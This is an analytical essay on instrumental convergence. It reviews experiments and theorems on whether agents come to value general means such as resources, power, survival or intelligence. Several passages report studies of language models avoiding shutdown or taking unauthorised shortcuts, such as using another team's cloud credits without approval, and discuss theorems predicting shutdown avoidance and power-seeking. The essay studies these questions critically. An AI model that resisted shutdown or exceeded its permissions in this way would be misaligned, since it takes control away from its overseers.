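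Together these experiments give the argument some support. General means, such as education or savings, tend to be far removed from what they eventually provide, so a person may go on valuing them long after they have stopped being useful. The lag could be very long if the person rarely sees the results. Someone who has studied all her life may never see clear evidence that further study no longer serves her original purpose. But a lag is still different from a new end, and in Balleine's experiment the lag disappeared after a few disappointing meals.

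### Functional autonomy in people

The human examples are more striking but less well controlled. In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives become independent of the needs they grew out of. He called this functional autonomy. One of his examples was a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living, later became a wealthy banker, and still longed for the sea. Another was a miser who learned thrift when he was poor and kept hoarding after he became rich.

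The miser is perhaps the best everyday case of a general means that has become an end, since few means are as general as money. Yet Allport's critics complained that he had named a phenomenon without explaining it. Most habits die out when they stop being useful, and functional autonomy alone doesn't predict which ones will survive. The critics also suspected that other motives were keeping the supposedly independent ones alive. The banker might miss his youth or the company of a crew, and the miser might be afraid of becoming poor again. Nobody removed those other motives, as an experimenter can remove a rat's appetite for sugar, to see whether the longing for the sea or the hoarding continued.

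Rigoli notes that people mostly acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults. This suggests that acquired values can persist for decades, but it also supports the concession in *Human motivation* that most of the change is over by the end of adolescence.

Some AI researchers go further than Allport and doubt that there is a deep difference between means and ends. In their view, a child starts with a few early values and develops strategies that serve them. Those strategies become values too and produce further strategies, which also become values. The researchers compare this to the evolution of plants. Genes for chlorophyll are now almost impossible to replace because so many later genes depend on them. The chlorophyll genes just came first, though one could describe the later genes as means of passing them on. Similarly, some of a person's values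 would be harder to replace than others, and some would be able to overrule others, without any being final in a deeper sense.

One objection is that many people never grow to love their jobs. A job should be an ideal candidate for hardening from a means into an end, because it pays for food, housing, holidays and much else, and people go to work thousands of times. Yet many would resign if they won the lottery. People also come to love some things the first time they try them, before those things have been useful. A defender can reply that a job also brings boredom and tiredness, and that pay arrives weeks after the work, so conditioning would attach more value to the money than to the job. That may be true, but it would mean that a means can be general, frequent and long-lasting without becoming an end.

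Another objection is that strategies may harden into values because a mind is too limited to keep recalculating. A mind that can plan straight from its existing values to an action has no need to create a new value along the way. Company founders face a similar choice when they hire staff, who bring wishes of their own that the founders may later find hard to resist. The founders accept this if they can't do the work themselves, but if they can, hiring someone with different wishes is just a disadvantage.

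Even if learned means do harden into ends, this gives little support to convergence. Advocates of this view expect the process to produce richer and more varied values, as evolution produced more varied organisms, because each person's strategies respond to particular circumstances. Allport's sailor came to love the sea, and his miser came to love money. Convergence on a single value requires a further reason why the more general of two hardened values should displace the other.

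### Artificial agents that keep pursuing a useless means

Experimenters can make a means useless to an artificial agent. The key-hoarding agent that Thorstad describes comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it also tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

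A follow-up, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), helps explain why. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that values only chests, because both try to collect every key. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours to collect them, and the other doesn't. Keys were scarce in the original training mazes, so training did little to favor one goal over the other.

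This process differs from the one in the convergence argument, where a means later becomes an end. The agent may have learned to value keys as ends from the beginning, since this was an adequate guide to the mazes it had seen. The researchers tested the agent after its training had ended, so it had no chance to learn that extra keys were worthless. By the temporal-difference rule, the extra keys should lose their value if training continued in the new mazes.

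A machine that learns someone's goals by watching them can make a related mistake and treat that person's means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may want to be healthy, and her AI assistant can't tell which from the choice alone. The paper argues that common methods of learning from human choices fail to separate the two, and shows with a simple model that the result can be very bad. In this kind of mistake, a means becomes an end in the goals the assistant learns, while Alice's own values don't change.

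Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated something closer to a human upbringing. Their agent moved around a small grid with three obstacles and a green square. It received a small penalty for each step forward and a reward of 0.4 from a simulated caregiver for reaching the square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left. An ordinary learning agent soon stopped going to the square and its performance fell to zero, another case of extinction. A second agent had an extra component that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards and supplied them internally once the caregiver left. This agent kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

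By that point the agent got no external reward for reaching the square and every step still carried a penalty, so this is a clear case of a value that outlived its source. However, the result follows from the design. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built a component that turns remembered approval into present reward, and nothing in the simulation corrected it once the caregiver had left. They showed that such a component is enough to sustain a value, but not whether learning would produce one without it being built in. When they trained the component on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to go round in loops that its internal reward favoured and reached the square less often, so the value neither stayed the same nor became more general.

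### What language models prefer

Researchers cannot raise a large language model from infancy and watch its values form, so they have looked for instrumental values in the choices models make when asked. One set of experiments from 2025 used 20 short scenarios, each a two-step Markov process. Each scenario had two starting situations and two final outcomes, and each start led to each outcome with a set probability. For example, one start might lead to the good outcome 70% of the time and the other 20%. The researchers used a model's choices to work out how much it valued each starting situation and each outcome. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a model that values the starting situations purely as means should value them at 0.7 and 0.2.

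Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, which suggests that the models' preferences reflected how likely one situation really is to lead to another. This is decent evidence that the models treat some situations as means when they choose. But the experiment never made a means useless, so it can't show whether the models would then drop it. A model that liked a university degree for its own sake, about as much as its normal usefulness would justify, would also have passed.

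Later work raised a more basic doubt about whether such preferences motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the same kind of test on seven models and again found consistent preferences. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted about 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told each model that if its piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in its own ranking.

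If the models had wanted those outcomes in anything like the way people want things, they should have written better for the ones they preferred. Judges who didn't know which piece was which chose the one written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, since pieces written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. The promised outcome also had some effect, because the models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. The experiment covers only the quality of writing, and a model might act on its preferences elsewhere. Still, the result makes it risky to infer from a consistent ranking that a model has ends, or means it is prepared to work for.

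Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, came closer to a devaluation test. They had eight models play a game in which choosing 3 earned the most points but also brought a penalty on a scale from 0 to 10, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power. In another version, the models had to give up a point to get free time. A model might avoid shutdown because it wants to keep running, or because it can't score in later rounds once it is switched off. To separate these motives, the researchers added a sentence saying that this was the final round. If the models avoided shutdown only to earn more points, they should then have stopped avoiding it.

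The other results make it hard to believe that the models valued staying on for its own sake, even though some aversions persisted and some grew. Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, only 5 showed a meaningfully coherent trade-off and 26 showed no trade-off at all. The final-round test also used only 10 answers at each level of penalty, compared with 50 in the main experiment. Choices this unstable could easily change for reasons unrelated to ends or means. The word "deletion" may also trigger a trained response regardless of the round.

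### What language models do

Other researchers have examined what models do when they have tools and a task. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko object that such tests often cover a single family of behaviours or put models under unusual pressure. They built seven office and computing tasks that are more ordinary, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a model has to stop a cloud service from running out of money. It can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval.

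Ten models used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. When the official route was open and the rules forbade the shortcut, models used the shortcut in 4 of 210 attempts. When the researchers blocked the official route, the number rose to 37. Telling the models that the task was critically important made no difference.

One comparison bears on whether the models wanted the shortcut for itself. The rules permitted the shortcut in two versions of the tasks, but it helped in only one. The models took it in about 17 of 210 attempts when it helped and about 1 of 210 when it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. One would expect this if they valued the shortcut only as a means.

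This is probably the clearest separation of the two in current language models, but it tests a new choice rather than an established one. The shortcut was useless from the start, and the model had never benefited from it during the task, whereas Balleine's rats had pressed their lever many times before he fed them. A comparable experiment would let a model rely on a shortcut for a long time, make the shortcut useless, and then measure how long the model kept using it.

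Familiar objects may already carry some of that history from training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key in place. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its 100 attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes to the goal, it collected a useless key in 67.3% of its attempts.

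Here a language model does pursue a means that has no use, although only some of the time. In the grid without a door, 97.2% of its moves were the best available, so it made few mistakes, and even random ones would take it towards the key fairly often. The model could also behave this way without valuing keys for their own sake. Keys usually have a use in the stories, games and puzzles that people write, so picking one up is a sensible guess for a system trained on them. As with the rats, testing whether the key has become an end would require giving the model repeated experience of useless keys and seeing whether it pursued them less.

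None of these experiments on artificial agents compared a general means with a narrow one. Keys are narrow means. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included more general means, such as computing power and continued operation, but did not measure whether models kept pursuing them longer than narrow ones after they stopped being useful. The claim that the most general means lasts longest therefore rests mainly on arithmetic like the five-purpose tool example and on Skinner's conjecture about generalised reinforcers.

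## Does a longer time horizon lead different goals to the same course of action?

A long time horizon might lead agents with different final values to act alike without changing what they value. In 2010 Jacob Cannell argued on LessWrong that an agent whose planning horizon extends to infinity will put all its resources into expanding its intelligence, whatever its long-term goals. If so, an AI that wanted paperclips and one that wanted human happiness would do the same things for the foreseeable future.

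Cannell illustrated this with a version of chess or Go in which the winner may arrange all the pieces however it likes, including the captured ones. One AI might want the pieces to form a smiley face, and another might want a spiral. Neither can arrange anything until it has won, so both try to win. Cannell thought that at the limits of intelligence they would make exactly the same moves until the game was over. Another participant objected that this still left a wide range of possible futures, many of them undesirable. Cannell replied that in theory there is only one best path. He treated whether we would like that path as a separate, harder question.

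### What the game assumes

The two AIs play alike because neither cares about anything that happens before the game ends. A third AI that wants its bishops to survive the game will refuse exchanges that the others would accept, and may lose games that they would win. Even the first two may make different moves, since a player with a large advantage often has several ways to win.

An agent with a long time horizon can still care about what happens along the way. It can plan for a million years and want never to break a promise in that time. It may also care about speed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. If Sia first improved her mind or hoarded resources, the milk would arrive later.

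Cannell's game also ends, and the winner then stops playing and starts arranging things as it wants. An agent with an infinite horizon may never reach such a point. A simple model of investment shows why this matters.

### An investment example

Suppose an agent owns resources R that yield gR each year. It can reinvest the yield, which increases R, or spend it on its final goal. It cannot spend R itself, just as a manufacturer can't turn its factory into paperclips. The payoff is linear, so spending twice as much gets the agent twice as much of what it wants.

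Each year the agent can either spend or reinvest a unit of yield. Spending it gives a payoff of 1. Reinvesting it with s years left, and spending the extra yield in each of those years, gives g × s. Reinvesting is therefore better when more than 1/g years remain, and spending is better when fewer remain.

If g is 5%, 1/g is 20 years. The best plan for a 100-year horizon is then to reinvest the entire yield for 80 years and spend the entire yield for the last 20. Over 1,000 years, the agent should reinvest for 980 years and again spend for the last 20. With continuous compounding, the 100-year plan gives a total payoff of about 55 times the initial resources, compared with 5 times for spending the yield from the start.

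The calculation doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Agents devoted to paperclips, the digits of pi and human happiness would all reinvest for the first 80 years if they had the same opportunities and linear payoffs. A longer horizon extends the period in which they act alike, so Cannell is right to this extent. In this example, R could stand for money, machines or intelligence.

But the result depends on the shape of the payoff. Suppose an agent wants to keep a village fed, and spending c in a year leaves a shortfall of 1/c. Doubling the spending halves the shortfall, so the first units matter much more than later ones. If the agent has no end date, doesn't discount the future and wants the smallest total shortfall, its best plan at a 5% yield is to spend half the yield every year from the start. Although this agent is as far-sighted as an agent can be, it would act differently from a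 paperclip maximiser on the first day.

### When the horizon has no end

With a linear payoff, the agent should reinvest whenever more than 20 years remain. If there is no end date, more than 20 years always remain, so an agent that keeps following this rule never spends anything on its final goal. There is also no best year to start spending, because any plan that starts in a particular year eventually falls behind one that starts later.

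Discounting stops the agent from deferring for ever only if the discount rate is high enough. Suppose the agent discounts future payoffs at a rate of δ a year, so its yearly discount factor γ is about 1 − δ. A unit added to R is worth g/δ if the agent spends the extra yield for ever, compared with 1 if it spends the unit today. When g is greater than δ, reinvesting is better, and because the comparison is the same every year, the agent still defers for ever. When g is less than δ, it spends the whole yield from the start.

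For example, let g be 5% and δ be 3%. Spending from the start is worth about 1.7 times the initial resources, starting after 50 years about 4.5 times, and starting after 100 years about 12 times. If δ is 7%, spending from the start is worth about 0.7 times the initial resources, and waiting 50 years reduces this to about 0.26. So an agent with γ slightly above 0.95 never serves its goal, while an agent with γ slightly below 0.95 never builds up any means. An end date restores a sensible plan, which with δ at 3% is to start spending about 31 years before the end.

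The same arithmetic applies to an indefinite horizon. If there is a 3% risk each year that everything ends, the agent should weight later payoffs as if it discounted them at 3% a year. Waiting 50 years still raises its expected payoff from 1.7 to 4.5 times its initial resources, although it has only about a 22% chance of lasting that long. Each further delay looks worthwhile for the same reason, but if the agent accepts every one, the end will almost surely come before it has spent anything.

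An agent that understood this could choose a date and commit to it. The choice would be somewhat arbitrary, since a later date would have a higher expected payoff, but any date would be better than none.

### Turnpikes and the speed of light

Economists have proved related results called turnpike theorems. In 1958 Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow compared long-run growth to a journey by turnpike, or toll motorway. A driver going a long way will take the turnpike even if it is off the direct route, and drivers with different destinations will share it for most of the trip. Similarly, under suitable assumptions, the best long-term plan for an economy moves towards the mix of capital goods that grows fastest, stays close to it most of the time, and leaves it near the end to produce whatever the planner finally wants.

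The classic theorems assume that a plan's value depends only on its final stock of goods, much as Cannell's AIs judge a game by the final arrangement of the pieces. If consumption along the way also counts, the best plan can depend on what people want to consume.

Growth at a constant rate, as in the investment example or on a turnpike, can't continue forever because nothing travels faster than light. Bostrom considers an agent whose resources can therefore grow only polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of time. If they grow with the cube of time, the growth rate is 3% a year after 100 years and 0.3% after 1,000, and it eventually falls below any fixed discount rate.

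Bostrom argues that the agent would keep expanding past that point. Resources that a space probe will gain 100 million years from now have almost no present value, but neither do the resources needed to send the probe at that time, because the same discount factor applies to both.

This is compatible with the investment example, because an agent can start spending on its goal before it stops expanding. In the example, every unit the agent spent on its goal slowed its growth. Once the speed of light limits expansion, extra resources can't make it much faster, so the agent can keep sending probes and still spend most of what it has on its goal. Physical limits may therefore keep the agent from putting off spending forever, without stopping its expansion. Bostrom expects colonisation to stop eventually, when the accelerating expansion of the universe makes it impossible to go further.

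A modest goal might not stop an agent from accumulating resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less confidence than the last, but the agent would continue if checking had no downside and it had no better option. This argument requires a rather strange agent, since even a slight preference for leaving things alone would eventually outweigh the benefit of another check. However, Bostrom allows that a very high discount rate could discourage even a superintelligent agent from developing technology.

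### Measuring power

The investment example assumes that resources help with every goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, tried to derive a preference for general means from the structure of an agent's environment. They mention turnpike theory as related work. Their environments are Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. They define the power of a state as follows:

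POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an agent gets from state s onwards if it acts optimally. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power should reflect only what the agent can do next. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The factor at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is therefore high in states from which an agent could do well at many different goals.

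One of their examples shows how the horizon matters. From one starting state, the agent can immediately choose between two states and stay there forever. From another, it must wait one step before choosing among three. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. On average, the best of two such numbers is 2/3, the best of three is 3/4, and the reward while waiting is 1/2. The first starting state therefore has a POWER of 2/3, and the second has (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. The second starting state has more POWER only if γ is greater than 2/3.

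Turner and colleagues' original theorems assume that the rewards of different states are drawn independently from the same distribution, so no state is more likely than another to be good. Under this assumption, an action that gives the agent strictly more options than an alternative is more likely to be optimal. An action gives strictly more options if, after some states are relabelled, the agent can do everything it could have done after the alternative, and more. This result doesn't require a long horizon.

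Another theorem concerns long time horizons. When the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, optimal agents tend to go wherever they can reach more long-run patterns of behaviour, such as states they can stay in for ever or loops they can repeat. Suppose one door leads to 99 states where the agent could stay for ever, and a second door leads to only one, in which it is shut down. A very far-sighted agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, and each of the 100 states is equally likely to be the best, so the first door is the right choice for 99% of goals.

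This resembles Cannell's game, because as γ approaches 1 the rewards from any journey of fixed length stop mattering. But the same calculation shows that the agents agree only about the door. Those that take the first door then spread out evenly over 99 different states. They share that door because they have different preferred states and it leads to all 99 of them.

There is also no horizon long enough for every goal. Each reward function has some value of γ beyond which its best policy stops changing, but that value can be arbitrarily close to 1. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent must choose between a reward of r and a reward of 1 that takes one step longer to reach. It chooses r until γ exceeds r, so if r is 0.999, an agent with a γ of 0.99 still takes the quicker reward.

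The more powerful option is also not always more likely to be optimal. In another small environment, with γ at 0.12 and rewards that tend to be high, the best path has about a 91% probability of going through the less powerful of two states.

The final version of the theorems replaces independent rewards with a symmetry argument, which Thorstad explains in detail. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less chooses shutdown. If the rewards are swapped among the states in every possible way, most of the resulting agents avoid shutdown, because there is only one shutdown state and several others. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action when at least as many of these rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

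Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the results beyond perfectly optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures whose targets can be changed by adjusting their parameters. It also showed that the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows as more power is at stake. The extension answers the objection that no real agent is optimal, but a result about the proportion of settings doesn't establish which ones training is likely to produce.

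### Experiments in mazes

Later experiments calculated POWER for agents moving around grids, with each cell's reward drawn independently from a uniform distribution. On a three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners because an agent at the centre has more moves and is never more than two steps from any other cell.

The effect of the horizon was clearer in a maze. With γ at 0.01, an agent cares about little beyond its next step. All the junctions had roughly the same high POWER, the corridors had less, and the dead ends had the least. With γ at 0.99, POWER was highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze, which were fairly close to every other cell. The researchers found the same pattern in an irregular grid of 220 cells. They suggested that far-sighted agents might compete for the same few positions. In further experiments with two agents, they found that even when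 the agents' goals didn't conflict, the agents still tended on average to compete over useful positions.

The maps can exaggerate the effect of a long horizon, however, because the researchers coloured each one relative to its own highest and lowest values. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move in either direction between two states in one step, the states' POWER differs by less than (1 − γ)/γ. Neighbouring cells in a maze can therefore differ by only about 0.01 when γ is 0.99, and by only about 0.001 when γ is 0.999. Very patient agents agree about which cell is best, but each hardly cares which cell it is in, since it has plenty of time to walk to any other.

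A long horizon therefore makes an agent strongly prefer to keep its options open mainly when it can't undo its choices, as with permanent shutdown. An agent in the wrong corridor can turn back. The experiments also measured how valuable each position was to an agent that didn't yet know its goal. An agent that knows which cell it wants goes there, and passes through the middle of the maze only if it is on the way.

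Having more options can even be a disadvantage when other agents are involved. Suppose a seller would accept any price above $5,000 for a car, and the buyer would pay up to $10,000. If the buyer can convincingly commit to paying no more than $5,000, he gains bargaining power by giving up options.

### Can we treat goals as random?

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by assuming that Sia's desires are random and asking which choices would be rational given those desires. Like Thorstad, he is concerned with what an agent would pursue, not just what would help it.

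Gallow finds three general biases in Sia's choices. She tends to preserve her desires, to choose actions that leave less to chance, and to choose actions that give her more choices later. He finds no similar bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. This counts against Cannell's claim in particular, which is about cognitive enhancement.

Some readers of a draft objected that Gallow was comparing the wrong things. Suppose Sia has ten plans, and nine of them begin with improving her technology. Random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two plans. But the best of the ten will begin with improving her technology nine times out of ten, and this is what people usually mean by instrumental convergence.

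Gallow agreed that Sia has some bias towards a first step that leads to more plans, but replied that such a step also tends to leave more to chance, which Sia is biased against. An agent that can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between them will never strictly prefer the coin toss. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. A longer horizon probably strengthens both, since it allows more later choices but also gives more time for things to go wrong, so it doesn't settle which is stronger.

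Tarsney replaces discounted rewards with decision trees that end in a finite set of outcomes, and lets the agent assign any utilities to those outcomes. On his account, an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If a choice expands that range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, then every agent that maximises expected utility and values some outcomes more than others will prefer it. If the choice expands the range in only some directions, a randomly chosen agent is still more likely than not to take it.

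Most real choices expand the range in some directions and shrink it in others, and agents might disagree about these choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, prefers the first option because it gives an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, prefers the second because it gives 1/2 instead of 1/3. Cases like this are why Tarsney has doubts about using power to predict behaviour.

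The disagreement disappears if an agent can get absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because both agents would want that. Cannell's game is such a case, since the winner controls the whole board. This helps explain why convergence looks so complete in the game.

Even then, an agent may not want to risk an attempt at absolute power. If it already expects a utility of 0.6, and the attempt would bring 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. A longer horizon makes one-off losses less important, because the agent has more time to recover from them, but it doesn't do the same for a risk of permanent failure, because the agent would lose everything it could have done afterwards.

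Thorstad mainly objects to inferring which goals an agent is likely to have from the ways its goals could be rearranged. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with these values swapped would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. He expects the same to hold for an AI system that has learned its values reasonably well from reasonably good training.

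He also describes a problem he calls Dreamland. Suppose we replace an agent's single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that it can never leave, such as states in which it counts different numbers of sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is a good prediction, and engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, and counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

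A defender can accept that sheep-counting states are much alike and still argue that the real world has many outcomes that differ in ways agents care about, while being switched off leads to very few. This is plausible, but it relies on knowing what agents are likely to care about, and the theorems were meant to hold without that knowledge. Tarsney's position is more modest because he doesn't claim that actual AI systems will have random goals.

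### Which readings a long horizon supports

A long horizon supports the behavioural reading for agents that want as much as possible of something, care little about what happens along the way, and can't easily undo their early choices. The support is much weaker for agents that don't meet these conditions. For example, Sia fetches the milk at once, and the agent feeding a village starts spending on the first day.

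The investment example and the theorems don't support the psychological reading, because in both the agent's final values are fixed from the start. If an agent became attached to its investments after looking after them for 980 years, the cause would be conditioning, not how far ahead it looked.

An agent that wants paperclips but keeps putting off making them to reinvest its resources could behave forever just like an agent that values resources for their own sake. If both were convinced that the world would end in ten years, the first would start making paperclips at once, while the second would continue to accumulate resources.

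On the selection reading, the example shows only that agents that reinvest will own more than agents that spend. This could matter when they compete, but an agent can reinvest without valuing resources for their own sake. On the normative reading, an agent that always reinvests achieves none of its original goal, which is a reason to doubt that an agent ought to treat the means as its end.

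## Is intelligence the most general instrument?

An agent that keeps reinvesting still has to decide what to invest in, and the earlier investment example gave no reason to prefer intelligence to money or machines. The argument in *Human motivation* holds only if intelligence, or the curiosity that drives it, is a better investment than every other general means.

Intelligence isn't on every list of general means, and lists that include it don't always rank it first. EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis*, a short reference entry, names self-preservation, goal preservation and resource acquisition as aims that people commonly expect advanced AI systems to share. Bostrom's longer list includes cognitive enhancement but doesn't rank it above the others.

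### The candidates

*Human motivation* proposes cognition, with curiosity as the drive behind it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) finds that AI researchers generally use "intelligence" to mean a general ability to achieve goals. In that sense, intelligence helps with every goal by definition. But a company that buys a second factory also becomes better at achieving its goals, without becoming any cleverer. To compare intelligence with factories we need a narrower sense, so "cognition" here means prediction, planning and learning.

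Computing power is the capacity to carry out calculations, and Hollerith gave it a large role in goal system zero. It is an input to cognition, but running a bad program on a faster computer only produces the wrong answer sooner. Resources are the matter, energy and money that an agent can use, and they appear on both Bostrom's list and the EA Forum's.

Jamie Freestone's candidate for the most general instrument is survival. *There is only one goal or drive* (2023) argues that self-perpetuation is the only thing that deserves to be called a goal, because all other goals depend on it. A machine has to keep itself going to make paperclips, but it can keep itself going without making any. Freestone's main example is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. It glows only when it detects chemical signals from many others of its kind, which means it is inside the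 squid. The glow hides the squid from predators below, and the squid supplies the bacterium with sugar. Freestone thinks it would be backward to treat the bacterium's survival as a by-product of its glowing.

This is a persuasive account of why bacteria glow, but a less persuasive one of what agents want. One reader replied that many people want sex without children, although the desire for sex presumably evolved because it produced children. Freestone also concedes that some parasites kill their hosts and die with them.

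Being a precondition doesn't make survival the most valuable means either. Breathing is a precondition of everything a person does, but someone with plenty of air has no reason to seek more. An agent that is already fairly safe may do better to spend its next hour on something other than its own safety.

### Empowerment

The remaining candidates try to measure an agent's options directly. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) begins with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even when they have no wine to open. They seem to value being prepared, and they don't reach this view by comparing possible lives with and without corkscrews.

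In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a single measure of this preparedness. They had noticed that money gives a person more choices, that high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and that good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. Their measure, empowerment, is the amount of control an agent has over what it will later perceive:

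E = max I(Aₜⁿ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Aₜⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent's sensors register n steps later. I is the mutual information between them, which is the average number of bits that knowing the actions provides about the sensor reading. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action sequences. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity and use it to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions through the world to its sensors.

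When the result of each action is certain, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results it can reach and tell apart. An agent with a hundred possible actions has 0 bits if it perceives the same result from all of them, and 1 bit if it can bring about either of two results that it can tell apart. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives it 5.93 bits. A dead agent has 0 bits because it can't affect what happens.

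Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. An agent that could see and push the box had up to 7.79 bits, because it could control the box's final position as well as its own. When the agent could push the box but not see it, the figure fell back to 5.93 bits.

What an agent seeks when it maximises empowerment depends on what it senses, so empowerment may not be the universal means that the argument needs, even though its definition doesn't mention goals. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, a 2026 paper, uses a sensor to pick out the parts of the future that an agent wants to control. Two agents with different sensors could therefore maximise the same formula in different ways.

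An agent can also have options that are of no use to it. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagine an animal with eyes in a place with no light. If running the eyes takes resources, selection for empowerment will remove them. But if the animal can make a flash that its own eyes can see, selection will preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing does the animal any good. Salge and colleagues also point out that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal that lies in a state with little empowerment, such as sitting at the end of a blind alley.

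A long horizon can even remove the guidance that empowerment gives. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that five-step empowerment varied from 3.46 bits in the worst cell to 5.52 in the best, which gave an agent reason to prefer some cells to others. If the agent looks 100 steps ahead, it can get from any cell to any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do everything see no structure in the world. POWER also evened out when agents became very patient and could retrace their steps. Death would still rank below every cell of the maze, but the agent would have no reason to prefer one cell to another.

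### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, approach freedom of action through physics. They imagine a force that pushes a system towards states from which its future could unfold in the greatest variety of ways:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

The force F acts on the system in its present state, X₀. S_c is the entropy of the paths the system might follow over the next τ units of time. It is high when many different paths are about equally likely. The symbol ∇ means the force points in the direction in which S_c rises fastest from X₀, and T_c scales the force's strength.

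Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four simple systems. A particle in a box moved to the middle, where it was farthest from the walls. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it, since an upright pole can easily fall to any other angle. In the third simulation, a large disc knocked a small disc into a narrow tube, which freed another disc that the large one couldn't reach. In the fourth, two discs together pulled both ends of a string to bring an object within reach. They compare the last two simulations with tests of tool use and cooperation in animals.

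Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* reports Wissner-Gross's broader conjecture that intelligent behaviour emerges from an agent's effort to keep its future freedom of action. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* calls this the exact opposite of the usual science-fiction story, in which machines become intelligent and then try to take over the world. If the conjecture is right, freedom of action is the more basic value, and intelligence results from pursuing it. Simon DeDeo, a researcher who was not an author, told the site that the paper was "provocative" and "not science as usual".

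However, the simulations don't show that intelligent behavior can arise without intelligence. To calculate the force, a computer has to work out how the system might evolve from each nearby state. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent would sample possible futures from a learned model of its world. Learning a model and using it to compare futures is a good part of what most people mean by intelligence.

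Empowerment and causal entropy also define freedom differently. The causal entropic force vanishes in a world without chance, whereas empowerment still works there, as it did in the maze. Conversely, a state with many random outcomes can have high path entropy even if the agent controls none of them. A passenger in a runaway car, for example, has an uncertain future but very little control over it.

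### The case for intelligence

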